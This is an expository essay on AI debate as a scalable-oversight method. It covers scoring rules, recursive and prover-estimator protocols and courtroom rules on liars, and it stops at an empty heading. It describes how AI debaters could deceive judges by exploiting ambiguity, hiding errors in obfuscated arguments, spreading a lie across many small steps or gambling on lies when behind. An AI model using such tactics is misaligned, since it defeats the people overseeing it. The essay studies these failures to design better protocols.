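By the end of the exchange, Demski thought there was a solution, though a fiddly one, to his worry that the judge would favour the first speaker. He was still not convinced that debaters would break long arguments into steps that people could check. He thought debate was easier to defend if its supporters claimed only that it could find and test arguments short enough for a person to follow. Christiano replied that he mostly cared about the more ambitious claim, that debate can settle questions whose full justification is too long for any person to read.

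### Scoring each refutation

In a later essay, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski proposed scoring every turn instead of giving one verdict at the end. A debater who convincingly refutes a statement gets 1 point, and the debater who made the statement loses 2. Debaters lose no points for conceding. In his example, someone asks how to spend $100, and AI 1 recommends buying a kitten. AI 2 objects that the person may soon move to a flat that doesn't allow pets. If the objection convinces the judge, AI 2 gets 1 point and AI 1 loses 2.

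The penalty has to be larger than the reward because the debate may end before anyone exposes a lie. Suppose AI 1 has no honest reply but can think of a convincing false one, and there is a 10% chance that the debate will end before AI 2 refutes it. If the reply earns 1 point and the penalty for being refuted is also 1 point, AI 1 can expect to gain 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 points by lying. With a penalty of 2 points, it can expect to lose 0.8 points, so it should concede.

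The same penalty can also deter honest criticism. In the discussion of the essay, Shah described a debater who lies and an opponent who could refute the lie but expects another convincing lie in reply. If the chance of that reply is above 50%, the opponent does better by staying silent, and the lie goes unchallenged. Vojtěch Kovařík had separately argued that debates should remain zero-sum because other payoffs can give debaters a reason not to point out each other's flaws.

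Shah also argued that no scoring rule could make honesty the only equilibrium if every statement, true or false, had a refutation that convinced the judge. The debaters would then see no difference between honest and dishonest statements. Demski agreed and conceded that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring to a zero-sum game. He still hoped that training might favour honesty if honest refutations were easier to find than dishonest ones.

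### A model of a judge who follows the evidence

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model of debate with a belief-based judge. It describes the world as a list of facts, called features, each of which has a value between 0 and 1. The question asks for a number that depends on some of these features, such as the probability that a plan will work. The debaters give answers a₁ and a₂ and then take turns revealing one feature at a time, up to N features each. The judge starts with accurate probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule and ends with an estimate e. The first debater's reward is

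> |e − a₂| − |e − a₁|

and the second debater gets the negative of this. A debater therefore does well if its answer is closer to the judge's final estimate than its opponent's is. The judge ignores the fact that the debaters choose which features to reveal, so this judge would not infer anything from missing evidence.

Kovařík and Carey left lies out of their analysis. They reasoned that a debater does better not to lie if an opponent can point out the lie and the judge can test and penalise it. This assumes that the judge will penalise lies, which may not happen under belief-based judging. The judge in their model can still reach the wrong answer even when both debaters say only true things.

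The correct answer wins if it depends on no more than N features, because either debater has time to reveal them all. With one more relevant feature, the result can be as wrong as possible. Suppose a trip to Alaska will work only if ten bookings are confirmed, and the judge starts by giving each booking a 50% chance. All ten are confirmed, but Alice has time to reveal only five, while Bob spends his turns describing beaches. The judge should then give the trip a 0.5⁵ chance of working, or about 3%. A debater with the wrong answer can therefore win without lying if the correct answer takes longer to prove.

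A debater can also waste the opponent's time by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. Alice's passport objection to Bali could do this, because Bob has to use a turn to explain the expedited service. In a harsher version of the model, the opponent needs several turns to answer one objection, and the judge may run out of patience first.

Having the last word can be an advantage under belief-based judging too. When the debaters in the model give different answers and both play optimally, whoever argues second can expect a reward equal to the gap between their answers. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest checking whether the result changes much when the debaters swap places. If it does, the debate probably isn't a good guide to the truth. The advantage disappears when each argument is independent evidence, because each debater then presents its strongest arguments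 and the order makes no difference.

All these results assume that the debaters play optimally. Kovařík and Carey warn that weaker debaters may use new kinds of fallacious argument, and that a stronger debater may win even when the question favours its opponent. A losing debater may also complicate the debate to make the result less predictable.

### Debaters who are good but not perfect

Irving and colleagues had the same concern about imperfect play. They hoped that debaters close to an equilibrium would still try to be honest, so they might miss some arguments but wouldn't deliberately mislead the judge. But they admitted they had no solid argument for this.

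A debater who is behind has little to lose by taking risks. In Go, a losing player may start a risky fight that will probably make the final score worse but might win the game. Irving and colleagues expected the same behaviour in debates where only winning counts. The debater might search for a subtle argument that could win the debate, which would be useful, or might try a lie.

The lose-if-caught rule does little to stop this. Suppose a lie would again add 10 points to Alice's chance of winning if Bob missed it, but she starts with a chance of only 5%. She has at most 5 points to lose, so lying improves her chance of winning unless Bob catches at least 67% of lies, compared with 14% when she started at 60%. The rule least deters debaters who are already losing, and they will often be the ones with the wrong answer.

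Irving and colleagues suggested using a score between −1 and 1 instead of a simple win or loss. Even a debater that was already behind would then have a reason to avoid gambles that lowered its average score, although the judge would have to provide more information. If the score depended only on the judge's belief about who is right, getting caught in a small lie would still lower it very little. A fixed deduction for each exposed falsehood, like the 2 points in Demski's scoring, would lower a losing debater's score as much as a winning one's.

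Any penalty also works only if opponents keep catching lies. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and one of them starts lying again and wins for a while. In the first example, lying would again be an advantage once Bob caught fewer than 14% of lies, even if a caught lie forfeited the whole debate. Training against a pool of opponents saved from earlier stages sometimes prevents such cycles but isn't guaranteed to.

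## When one false statement does settle the question

In the holiday debates, Bob could catch Alice in a falsehood that had nothing to do with where the judge should go. Recursive debate is meant to prevent this. The debaters narrow a disputed claim to one of its parts, then to a part of that part, until the judge can check what is left. If the rules work as intended, Alice's answer depends on the last claim the judge checks, so an error there counts against that answer.

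### Counting by halves

Irving and colleagues explain the idea with prime numbers. A judge wants to know how many primes there are up to a very large number. The judge can test one number at a time, but there are far too many to test. Alice states a total and a count for the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts must be wrong too, because correct counts would add up to the correct total. Bob says which half is wrong, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge tests whether that number is prime, and the result decides the debate.

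Each round halves the range, so a million numbers take about 20 rounds and a billion take about 30. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number. Alice's best strategy is to give the true total, since Bob then has no winning reply.

Adding up a short list of numbers, as in Demski's dialogue about sums, is an example small enough to work through step by step. Suppose the list is 7, 3, 9, 4, 6, 2, 8, 5, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. The first four numbers add up to 23 and the last four to 21, so the total is 44, but Alice claims it is 45.

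| Alice's claim | Correct sum | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| The total is 45 = 23 + 22 | 44 = 23 + 21 | The 22 |
| The last four numbers make 22 = 8 + 14 | 21 = 8 + 13 | The 14 |
| The last two numbers make 8 + 5 = 14 | 13 | Nothing is left to split, so the judge adds 8 and 5 |

Alice could have put the error somewhere else, for example by claiming 24 for the first half. But she can't avoid making one, because parts that add up to 45 can't all be correct. A judge who accepts the parts Bob didn't dispute can also work out the right total, 23 + 8 + 13 = 44.

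### Two errors that cancel

Now suppose Alice gives the correct total, 44, but splits it into 22 + 22. Her count is one too low for the first half and one too high for the second. Bob says the total is 43, which he splits into 22 + 21. He disputes Alice's second 22, and she splits it into 8 + 14. The judge checks the 14 and finds that it should be 8 + 5 = 13, so Alice loses even though her total is correct.

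The judge may also become confident in the wrong total. Both debaters said the first half makes 22, so neither challenged it. Adding 22, 8 and 13 gives 43, the total Bob claimed.

A wrong total guarantees that some part is wrong, but the total can still be right when a part is wrong. The judge can infer a wrong total from the wrong sum only if every unchallenged part is true. The unchallenged parts were all true when Alice claimed 45, but not when she claimed 44.

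Bob also has to pick a flaw that settles the question. If he had disputed the 23 when Alice claimed 45, she could have defended it truthfully and won with a false total. If Bob chose at random each time, he would reach the sum of 8 and 5 in only one debate out of four.

Finally, a debater with the right answer must be able to defend it without a false step. Alice could have defended 44 with 23 + 21, so her error was avoidable, and losing the debate might teach her to be more careful. On a harder question, she might know the answer but not a flawless argument for it. If debaters with the right answer never take a false step, a single catch proves that the answer is wrong. If they slip and get caught in 5% of debates, while Bob catches every wrong total, the likelihood ratio is 20. After a catch, a judge who started at even odds should be 95% sure that Alice's total is wrong.

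### The OpenAI physics debates

Few questions can be split into parts as neatly as a sum can. Barnes and colleagues took their physics problems from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Debaters who understood the physics argued before judges who didn't, with one debater defending the correct answer and the other a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

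Free-text debates didn't work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Debaters on the wrong side dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to change the subject. Judges lost track of which objections a debater had answered. Often the wrong-side debater broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were each true, so there was no false statement to catch.

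The team therefore introduced structured rules:

1. Both debaters support their position with two to four short claims.
2. Each can object to the other's claims, or to the way those claims fit together.
3. The debater facing an objection either concedes it or challenges it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches its limit on rounds, the judge decides the last, narrow dispute. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

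To make the test harder, the team let the wrong-side debater choose which challenged objection to pursue.

In the worked example, one debater says there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to whether there are four or five primes up to 10, and then to whether there are one or two between 5 and 10. The claim that there are two is ambiguous. If "between" includes 5, the two primes are 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, the only prime is 7. A debater who can switch between the two meanings can escape either objection.

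The same thing happened in the physics debates. A debater argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, which spills over. The debater could say that "the iceberg" meant only the ice when challenged on the displacement, and the ice and air together when challenged on the spill. The judge couldn't simply punish ambiguity, because honest debaters inevitably say ambiguous things too.

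The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the original statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. If its answer contradicts what the opponent says later, the debater can show the judge the contradiction. AI systems can be copied this way but people can't, so for human debaters the team had to invent substitutes, such as a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

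Barnes and colleagues also told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. A debater shown to have lied would therefore lose, and the judge could accept any claim both debaters agreed on. They thought spotting a lie would be much easier than weighing two whole arguments. They knew the assumption might be false. But they reasoned that if honesty beat every dishonest strategy under these rules, the best strategy would still be honest, however judges handled debates between two liars.

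When Alice defends 44 as 22 + 22, this instruction leads the judge to the wrong total. She has said something false, so the judge must treat Bob as honest and accept 43. Bob's count for the first half was also false, but the judge never checks it.

The team also worried that if the judge rewards only complete honesty, a debater may get no credit during training for lying less than before. A commenter on the write-up by Barnes and colleagues thought the rule might still train debaters to lie less, since the one who lies more often will usually be caught first. But the commenter added that this depends on how much judges reward a debater for being right about irrelevant points.

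### Returning to the original question

Christiano's later sketch would help with cancelling errors, because debaters go back to the original question after settling a smaller claim. Once the judge has found that 8 + 5 is 13, Alice receives a penalty for her 14. The debate then returns to the total, and she can make a new argument for it, this time saying that the first half makes 23 and the second half 21. Bob still says that the first half makes 22, so they now disagree about that half. They split it into 7 + 3 and 9 + 4, the judge finds that these make 10 and 13, and Alice wins on the total.

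The extra round takes more of the judge's time, and it helps only if Alice can repair her argument. It doesn't help if she knows 44 is right but can't find her second error.

### Many weak pieces of evidence

Some good arguments contain false parts. Suppose Alice argues for Alaska by citing nine travellers' reviews, and Bob proves that one is fake. He has refuted her if she claimed that all nine were genuine, but she may have meant only that most were.

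The judge could tell which she meant if Alice stated her confidence, as Irving and colleagues want debaters to do. If Alice says that each review has a 70% chance of being genuine, the judge should expect two or three fakes among the nine, and one fake doesn't count against her. If she says 99%, and the reviews are independent, there is only about a 9% chance of finding any fakes, so one fake is good evidence that she was overconfident.

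The reward must also make it worthwhile to state the right confidence. Suppose a review has an 80% chance of being genuine. Alice says 80%, Bob says 99%, and the judge then finds out whether it is genuine. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to what turned out to be true, Bob wins 80% of the time by exaggerating. The judge can instead penalise each debater by the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a genuine review as 1 and a fake as 0. Alice's average penalty is then

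> 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

Bob's is about 0.196, so exaggerating costs him.

The judge still has to combine the pieces. Irving and colleagues propose that one debater summarise the evidence while the other challenges any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they aren't sure it works in general.

Irving and colleagues also describe a case in which the conclusion is misleading although no single step is false. Suppose Alice forecasts a month of weather in Alaska by simulating it day by day, with a 50% chance of sun each day. If she can choose the random outcomes, she can make all 30 days sunny. Each sunny day is plausible, so Bob has no false step to point to, yet the chance of 30 sunny days in a row is about one in a billion. Bob could object to the run of sunshine itself, but they don't believe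 that every such case contains a pattern he could recognize as implausible.

### Errors that neither debater can find

When Alice claimed that the eight numbers made 45, Bob could add up each half himself. On harder problems he can't always check the parts of an argument this way, as the physics debates showed. Researchers use the term "obfuscated argument" for an argument that contains an error neither side can locate.

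A debater can make an argument with a hard-to-find flaw by accident. While playing both sides of a physics debate, Barnes believed that water from two pipes had to squirt equally far if no energy was lost, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the debater on the wrong side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. When playing the correct side, Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't say where the mistake was.

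*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives an example from cryptography. Take a number that is the product of two huge primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows this is false, but to show which range is wrong he would have to find a factor. He can explain the fast test to the judge, but Alice can reply that his explanation must contain an error somewhere too.

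Suppose Alice's argument breaks down into 1,024 small claims, only one of which is false, and Bob has to pick one at random to check. A wrong answer would survive an average of 1,023 debates out of 1,024, while a right answer defended without error would survive all of them. Surviving the debate therefore favours the answer by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.001, so the judge learns almost nothing when Bob fails to catch an error.

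A dishonest debater can also divide a lie into small errors. Barnes and colleagues imagine debaters who can count small ranges exactly but can only estimate large ones. Alice adds 8 to her best estimate for a large range and divides the excess evenly between the halves. After three splits, the excess in the disputed part is about 1, and from then on Bob's guesses will usually land on a part with no error. If 8 of 1,024 small ranges at the bottom contain an error, he has less than a 1% chance of reaching one.

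An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids the problem by making debaters write out the full argument in terms a person can judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a significant sacrifice, because recursive debate lets debaters spell out only the small part they dispute.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change Bob's job so that he no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates how likely each of those is to be true.

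In each round, the protocol compares Bob's estimate for a claim with the probability implied by his estimates for its parts. Alice gains in proportion to the difference if it is in the direction she predicted, and loses if it is in the other direction. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces Bob's next estimates. The possible rewards grow each round, so that an honest Alice who finally exposes a bad estimate earns more than she lost earlier. Alice also gets an initial reward that depends on how well Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

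Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice probably picks a true one, so his estimate is only 10 points too low. If she hides the error again among ten smaller parts, he will be off by about one point. So she gains very little from an argument whose flaw neither of them can find, whereas in the older recursive debates she would probably have won with it.

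But Bob can make the same estimates when all ten subclaims are true. If he gives each a 90% chance and treats them as independent, he gets only a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance that the whole claim is true. He then thinks a true claim is probably false, but Alice can show only that his estimate for each subclaim was 10 points too low.

To protect correct answers, Alice needs a stable argument, in which small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the conclusion even less. In the main theorem, if each subclaim's probability changes by less than some small amount, the conclusion's must change by less than half that amount. An exact sum is not stable, because one wrong part changes the total. A majority vote among many good sources can be stable, because a few mistakes rarely change which side has the majority. Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly,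 an assumption called provability.

If an argument isn't stable, Alice may lose even when she is correct, but Bob can still win on average when her answers are wrong. He needs somewhat more computation than she does, and the amount grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so that number has to stay small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that stability is necessary for the method to be useful but not for it to be safe.

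If Alice makes her argument stable by taking a vote among pieces of evidence, safety also requires that the pieces be independent. Fifty travel sites may agree that a road in Alaska is open, but if they all copied one article, their vote is no more reliable than that article. The protocol doesn't check for independence, so the judge has to establish it some other way.

The guarantees also hold only on average across many questions. If the assumptions hold for nearly all questions and training reaches the intended equilibrium, Alice will answer nearly all of them correctly. But her reward in a single debate is only imperfectly related to whether she was right, so someone watching can't treat that reward as proof.

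In a comment on the paper, Barnes praised the technical work but found the title a bit misleading, and she didn't think the paper should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Irving has written that later experiments on supervising AI systems were too underpowered to detect the problem. If so, the absence of obfuscated arguments in those experiments is not good evidence that such arguments are rare.

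It is also unclear whether training will reach the equilibrium the theory describes. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained agents in prover-estimator games. The agents settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or equilibria in which the debate conveyed no useful information.

### Objecting to fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler protocol for the same kinds of stable argument. Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can either choose a subclaim to debate further or show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

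In their example, a claim is true if most of the correct papers in a field support it. Alice says that two-thirds of the papers are correct and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most half of all the papers are correct and support it, so she must have misreported at least a sixth of them. Bob can pick one paper at random from the two-thirds she listed, without knowing where the flaws are, and have at least a 1 in 4 chance (1/6 divided by 2/3) of catching a false report. With a 1 in 4 chance each time, he would catch at least one false report in ten separate debates about 94% of the time.

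If Alice instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single false report could reverse the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets him object that the argument is too fragile. Alice then loses even if everything she said is true. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction when every step relies on fuzzy human judgement.

The number of debates needed still grows quickly with depth. If Bob has a 1 in 4 chance at each of three levels, he reaches a false claim in only 1 debate out of 64. Even so, this is far better than searching the nearly one million endpoints of a tree with 99 branches at each level. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it uses the judge's answers without relying on any pattern in them.

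Their guarantees are stronger than those for prover-estimator debate. They hold for each question instead of on average, and honest play is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. But Alice's guarantee requires her to report every subclaim correctly. Suppose she lists 66 of the 99 papers and has misread one. The other 65 are still a clear majority, so she is right about the claim, but she loses if Bob knows about the mistake and picks that paper.

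How Bob picks the paper therefore affects how much the judge learns. If Alice's claim were wrong, she would have misreported at least 17 of the 66 papers on her list, so a random pick would be at least 17 times as likely to turn up a false report as it would if she had misread only one. If a random pick does turn up a false report, a judge who started at even odds should be about 94% sure that her claim is wrong. If Bob instead searched the whole list for a mistake, he could find one whether her claim was wrong or she had misread a single paper, so the judge should learn much less from it.

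## How courts treat witnesses caught in a lie

Irving and colleagues call legal argument a useful analogy for AI debate because experts in court explain details to judges and juries who know nothing about their field. They thought people could design better debates if they understood when legal arguments reach the truth and when they fail. Jurors often learn that someone has lied and must still decide another question, such as whether the defendant committed the crime. Judges have spent at least two hundred years working out what to tell jurors about such lies.

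### False in one thing, false in everything

The best-known rule is the Latin maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, "false in one thing, false in everything". In its strict form, jurors who found that a witness had deliberately lied under oath had to disregard everything else the witness had said. Some American judges in the early nineteenth century defended this by arguing that a witness whom the jury had just caught committing perjury was no different from a convicted perjurer, whom the law at the time barred from testifying.

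Even the strict maxim is milder than the lose-if-caught rule, because jurors throw out the liar's testimony but the other side doesn't automatically win. Throwing it out can still decide a close case. In *Finley v. Hunt*, an 1878 Mississippi case, the trial judge told jurors that if the plaintiff or his main witness had testified falsely about any material matter, neither deserved belief about anything else. The conflicting evidence might have supported a verdict for either side. Chalmers held that the instruction was wrong because the maxim was only an "advisory suggestion" and the trial judge had turned it into a binding presumption.

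In *Shecil v. United States* (1915), the Seventh Circuit likewise said that jurors who believe a witness knowingly lied may reject all of the testimony but don't have to. New York's standard jury instruction still gives jurors this choice and adds that they may accept the parts they find truthful.

Courts also required the falsehood to be deliberate. In the Alabama case *Childs v. State*, one side wanted the judge to tell jurors that they could discard all of Bill Redus's testimony if his account of a conversation about a pistol was false. The appeal court thought falsity alone was not enough, since a witness may say something false by mistake. In 1910, the Oregon judge Slater quoted an explanation from John Henry Wigmore, the author of a leading American treatise on evidence. Wigmore wrote that a person can have a poor memory for one thing and a good one for another, but someone who deliberately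 lies once may be willing to do it again.

Wigmore explained the maxim but did not recommend it. He thought it was false if taken literally, because people who lie about one thing often tell the truth about others. He thought the version that only permits jurors to disbelieve a witness was useless, because they are already free to do so. In his 1909 dissent in *Turner v. State*, Smith noted that the Mississippi Supreme Court had called the doctrine "dangerous" in one case and "exploded" in another. He also objected that the jury instruction in *Turner* did not address whether the witness knew the testimony was false.

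### When a lie can support guilt

*Falsus in uno* is about how far to trust the rest of what a liar says. English courts have also had to decide whether a defendant's lie can be evidence of guilt. That question is closer to the one in AI debate, where the judge must decide whether catching one debater in a lie makes the other debater's answer more likely to be right.

The leading case is *R v Lucas (Ruth)* (1981). An accomplice who had already pleaded guilty gave detailed evidence against Ruth Lucas at her trial. The law then treated an accomplice's evidence with suspicion unless something else corroborated it. *Asad Bhatti v R* (Edis, 2025) explains that the trial judge told the jury that lies Lucas told in court could be that corroboration, even though she hadn't admitted them and no independent evidence had proved them. The Court of Appeal held that this was a serious error and allowed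 her appeal.

Parliament abolished the last of the old corroboration rules in 1994, but judges kept the warning about lies, now called the Lucas direction, which they had already begun using more widely. In *R v Goodway* (1993), reported in The Independent, the prosecution had used a defendant's lies to support eyewitness identifications, and the trial judge had not told jurors how to treat the lies.

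The Judicial College's *Crown Court Compendium* (2026) gives judges in England and Wales guidance on directing juries, though they don't have to follow its wording. In the July 2024 edition, Maddison, Ormerod and colleagues (2024), in *The Crown Court Compendium*, list three conditions that a lie must meet before it can support the case against a defendant:

1. The defendant admits the lie, or other evidence shows that it was a deliberate untruth and not the result of confusion or mistake.
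2. It relates to a significant issue.
3. The defendant did not tell it for a reason that doesn't point to guilt.

Jurors must ignore the lie unless they are sure of all three. If they are sure, they may treat it as some support for the prosecution, but they must not convict wholly or mainly because of it.

The first condition combines two questions, so there are four questions in all. A debate judge could ask each of them about a false statement by Alice:

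| Question | Why courts ask it | What a debate judge would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Was it deliberate? | Honest people misremember and misunderstand | Did Alice know that the expedited passport service existed? |
| Was it material? | A lie may have no bearing on the charge | Does the case for Alaska need this claim? |
| Does the motive point to the disputed fact? | Innocent people lie too | Would Alice have been less likely to say this if Alaska were the better holiday? |
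| Is there independent proof? | Jurors may otherwise count the accuser's word twice | Is there anything besides Bob's word to show that it was false? |

### Innocent reasons for lying

In the sample directions, judges remind jurors that an innocent defendant may have lied out of panic, fear that nobody would believe the truth, or a wish to protect someone else. Edis quotes a textbook that adds shame, the wish to hide disgraceful behaviour, and the wish to bolster a just cause. Maddison and colleagues likewise warn that a defendant may invent an alibi to strengthen a genuine defence. Alice may have invented the hotel award for the same reason.

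Whether a lie is evidence of guilt also depends on which two explanations the jury is comparing. In *R v Richens*, a man who had killed someone tried to conceal it and lied about it. He said he had been provoked, which would have made the crime manslaughter rather than murder. He would have had a reason to lie after either crime, so the lies were about equally likely under both, a likelihood ratio close to 1. The Court of Appeal thought a properly directed jury would have seen that the lies weren't evidence of murder rather than manslaughter. The same lies would have been much stronger evidence if he had denied being the killer. Edis agrees that the court decided *Richens* correctly but doubts that all of its reasoning on lies still applies, because the law on what suspects say in police interviews has since changed.

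Asad Bhatti's appeal raised a similar problem. Police found explosive chemicals and home-made devices in premises he used. He had told them he had never made explosives, although he had made nitroglycerine. By the time of the trial, the only dispute was why he had made and kept these things. He said he was experimenting and hoped to start a blasting business, while the prosecution said he had a terrorist purpose. His barrister argued on appeal that the judge should have told jurors that Bhatti might have had no terrorist purpose and lied because he feared nobody would believe him.

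The Court of Appeal upheld Bhatti's convictions. The trial judge had told jurors that people sometimes lie for reasons that don't point to guilt, and Bhatti had never clearly explained why he lied. This reasoning sensibly addresses whether the trial was fair, but not how much the lie should have changed anyone's belief. A hobbyist with home-made nitroglycerine also has a strong reason to deny making it. To judge how informative the denial was, jurors would have needed some idea of how much more likely a terrorist was to lie in that position than a hobbyist was.

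### Counting the same evidence twice

Sometimes jurors can decide that a witness lied only by first deciding the question in dispute. If a complainant says that the defendant hit him and the defendant denies it, a jury that believes the complainant must also conclude that the denial was false, and probably a lie. Maddison and colleagues say that judges don't need to give a lies direction in such a case. Telling jurors to use the lie as evidence would invite them to reason in a circle, by believing the complainant, concluding that the defendant lied, and then treating the lie as a new reason to believe the complainant.

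A debate judge can easily make the same mistake. Suppose Alice says a road in Alaska is open and Bob says it is closed. The judge trusts Bob a little more and puts the odds that the road is closed at 3:1, or 75%. If the judge then decides that Alice must have lied and multiplies the odds by 3 again, they rise to 9:1, or 90%, although the judge has learned nothing new. A link to the road authority's website would be new evidence, because it doesn't depend on trusting Bob.

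### Why the English rule is so cautious

Under Bayes' rule, a judge can give some weight to a falsehood that might have been a lie. In the earlier example with lies and honest mistakes, learning only that Alice's statement was false moved the judge from 50% to 61% in favour of Bob's answer. An English juror who isn't sure the falsehood was deliberate must ignore it, which would leave the figure at 50%. The English rule discards some information to protect defendants from jurors who make too much of a lie.

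The ban on convicting mainly because of a lie has a similar purpose. Suppose the other evidence gives a 10% chance that a defendant is guilty, and guilty people are ten times as likely as innocent ones to tell this lie. The lie raises the chance of guilt to about 53%, which is a large increase but far from enough to make a juror sure. In principle, a lie could be so much more likely from a guilty person that it proved guilt by itself. Courts don't allow jurors to convict on that basis, partly because jurors can easily overlook an innocent explanation for the lie.

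Lies by other witnesses need different treatment. Eady (2021), in *R v Pitcher*, considered the appeal of a man convicted of murdering John Kennett. He complained that the trial judge had given a lies direction about a prosecution witness, Sebastian Wierzchowski, who the defence suggested had lied because he was guilty himself. The Court of Appeal thought the judge was right to remind jurors that Wierzchowski might have had an innocent reason for lying, but would have preferred a direction that kept his lies more distinct from the defendant's. Wierzchowski's lies affected how much of his evidence the jury should believe, but they didn't prove that he was the murderer.

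Australian courts more clearly require the accuser to explain the lie. In *Edwards v The Queen* (1993), the majority of Australia's High Court reasoned that a lie ordinarily affects only the teller's credibility. For a lie to count as evidence of guilt, the prosecution must identify the exact lie and the circumstances that make it an implied admission. The jury must then find that the accused lied because he knew the truth would implicate him in the offence. The English direction instead has jurors rule out innocent reasons for the lie. A debate judge could similarly ask Bob to say which statement was false and why the truth would have hurt Alice's answer. Bob could do that for the passport, but he would struggle with the hotel award.

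### Errors on side issues

Common-law courts also limit a lawyer's attempts to prove a witness wrong about something unimportant. Under the collateral-matter rule, a lawyer may ask a witness about something that bears only on credibility, but generally has to accept the answer and can't call other evidence to contradict it. In the English case *Attorney-General v Hitchcock* (1847), the defence asked a witness whether he had claimed that officials offered him money to testify. He denied saying so, and the court did not let the defence prove that he had, because an offer he hadn't accepted had no bearing on the charge and didn't show that he was biased.

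The rule has exceptions for things that give a more general reason to distrust a witness, such as bias or a criminal record. Otherwise, it keeps disputes over trivia from taking up the trial. Alice could ask Bob for the name of Bali's airport, but if he got it wrong, she couldn't bring in other evidence to prove it. The drawback is that jurors may never learn about a real lie that should have reduced their trust in the witness. AI debates are short, so a designer might accept that drawback to stop debaters from using up their turns on harmless mistakes.

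Mistakes about minor details can also be a poor guide to whether a witness is right about the main point. Wells and Leippe (1981), in *How do triers of fact infer the accuracy of eyewitness identifications?*, staged a theft, asked witnesses to pick out the thief, and tested their memory for peripheral details of the scene. Witnesses who correctly identified the thief remembered fewer of those details than witnesses who picked an innocent person, probably because people who looked closely at the thief's face paid less attention to everything else. But mock jurors were less willing to believe an identification when cross-examination exposed the witness's poor memory for the details.

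Those jurors updated in the wrong direction. Suppose, for illustration, that cross-examiners catch 60% of accurate witnesses in a mistake about the room but only 50% of inaccurate ones. After hearing such a mistake, a juror who started at even odds should raise the chance that the identification was accurate from 50% to about 55%. The witnesses misremembered rather than lied, so the experiment doesn't show that deliberate lies about small details are harmless. But it does show why a judge shouldn't assume that someone who is wrong about a detail is more likely to be wrong about the main question.

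### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike an AI debater in training, a witness doesn't learn from thousands of verdicts. Jurors can therefore decide the case in front of them without worrying about how their verdict will shape future witnesses. The law treats lying as a separate crime, perjury, so a witness can go to prison for it even if the side that called him deserved to win. An AI debate with only one verdict has no separate penalty for lying, although Christiano's suggestion of penalising an untenable claim separately from the original question would supply one.

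Criminal courts also treat the two sides unequally. The prosecution usually has to make jurors sure of guilt, and the defendant doesn't have to prove anything. A debate judge normally starts with no such preference and has to choose one of two answers, so ignoring a doubtful lie doesn't protect either debater from a wrong verdict the way it protects a defendant. Defendants do sometimes have the burden of proof. On three of the charges, Bhatti had to prove that he had the explosives for a lawful purpose, and his credibility was central to that. Edis left open whether judges need to give a Lucas direction in such cases.

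Courts also separate witnesses, who report what they know, from advocates, who argue about what the evidence means. If a barrister makes a bad argument, jurors can reject it without asking whether she is honest. An AI debater does both jobs. Alice acts as a witness when she summarises a document the judge can't see, and as an advocate when she argues from facts that both debaters accept. If she lies elsewhere, the judge has a reason to doubt her summary but not her argument.

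The biggest difference is what the liar knows. A defendant usually knows whether he committed the crime, so jurors can ask whether he lied because he was guilty. A debater assigned a side may not know which answer is correct, and she wants the judge to choose hers either way. She therefore always has a reason to lie that doesn't suggest her answer is wrong. Read literally, the third English condition would require the judge to ignore nearly every lie she told, even if debaters on the wrong side lie more often.

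## Experiments with human judges

In 2023, researchers at New York University ran debates between people and let the judges decide how to treat a lie. The judges usually heavily penalized any debater they caught in an obvious lie. They picked the right answer in most of these debates, but in a few, the debater they caught lying was defending the right answer.

### Two experiments that found no benefit

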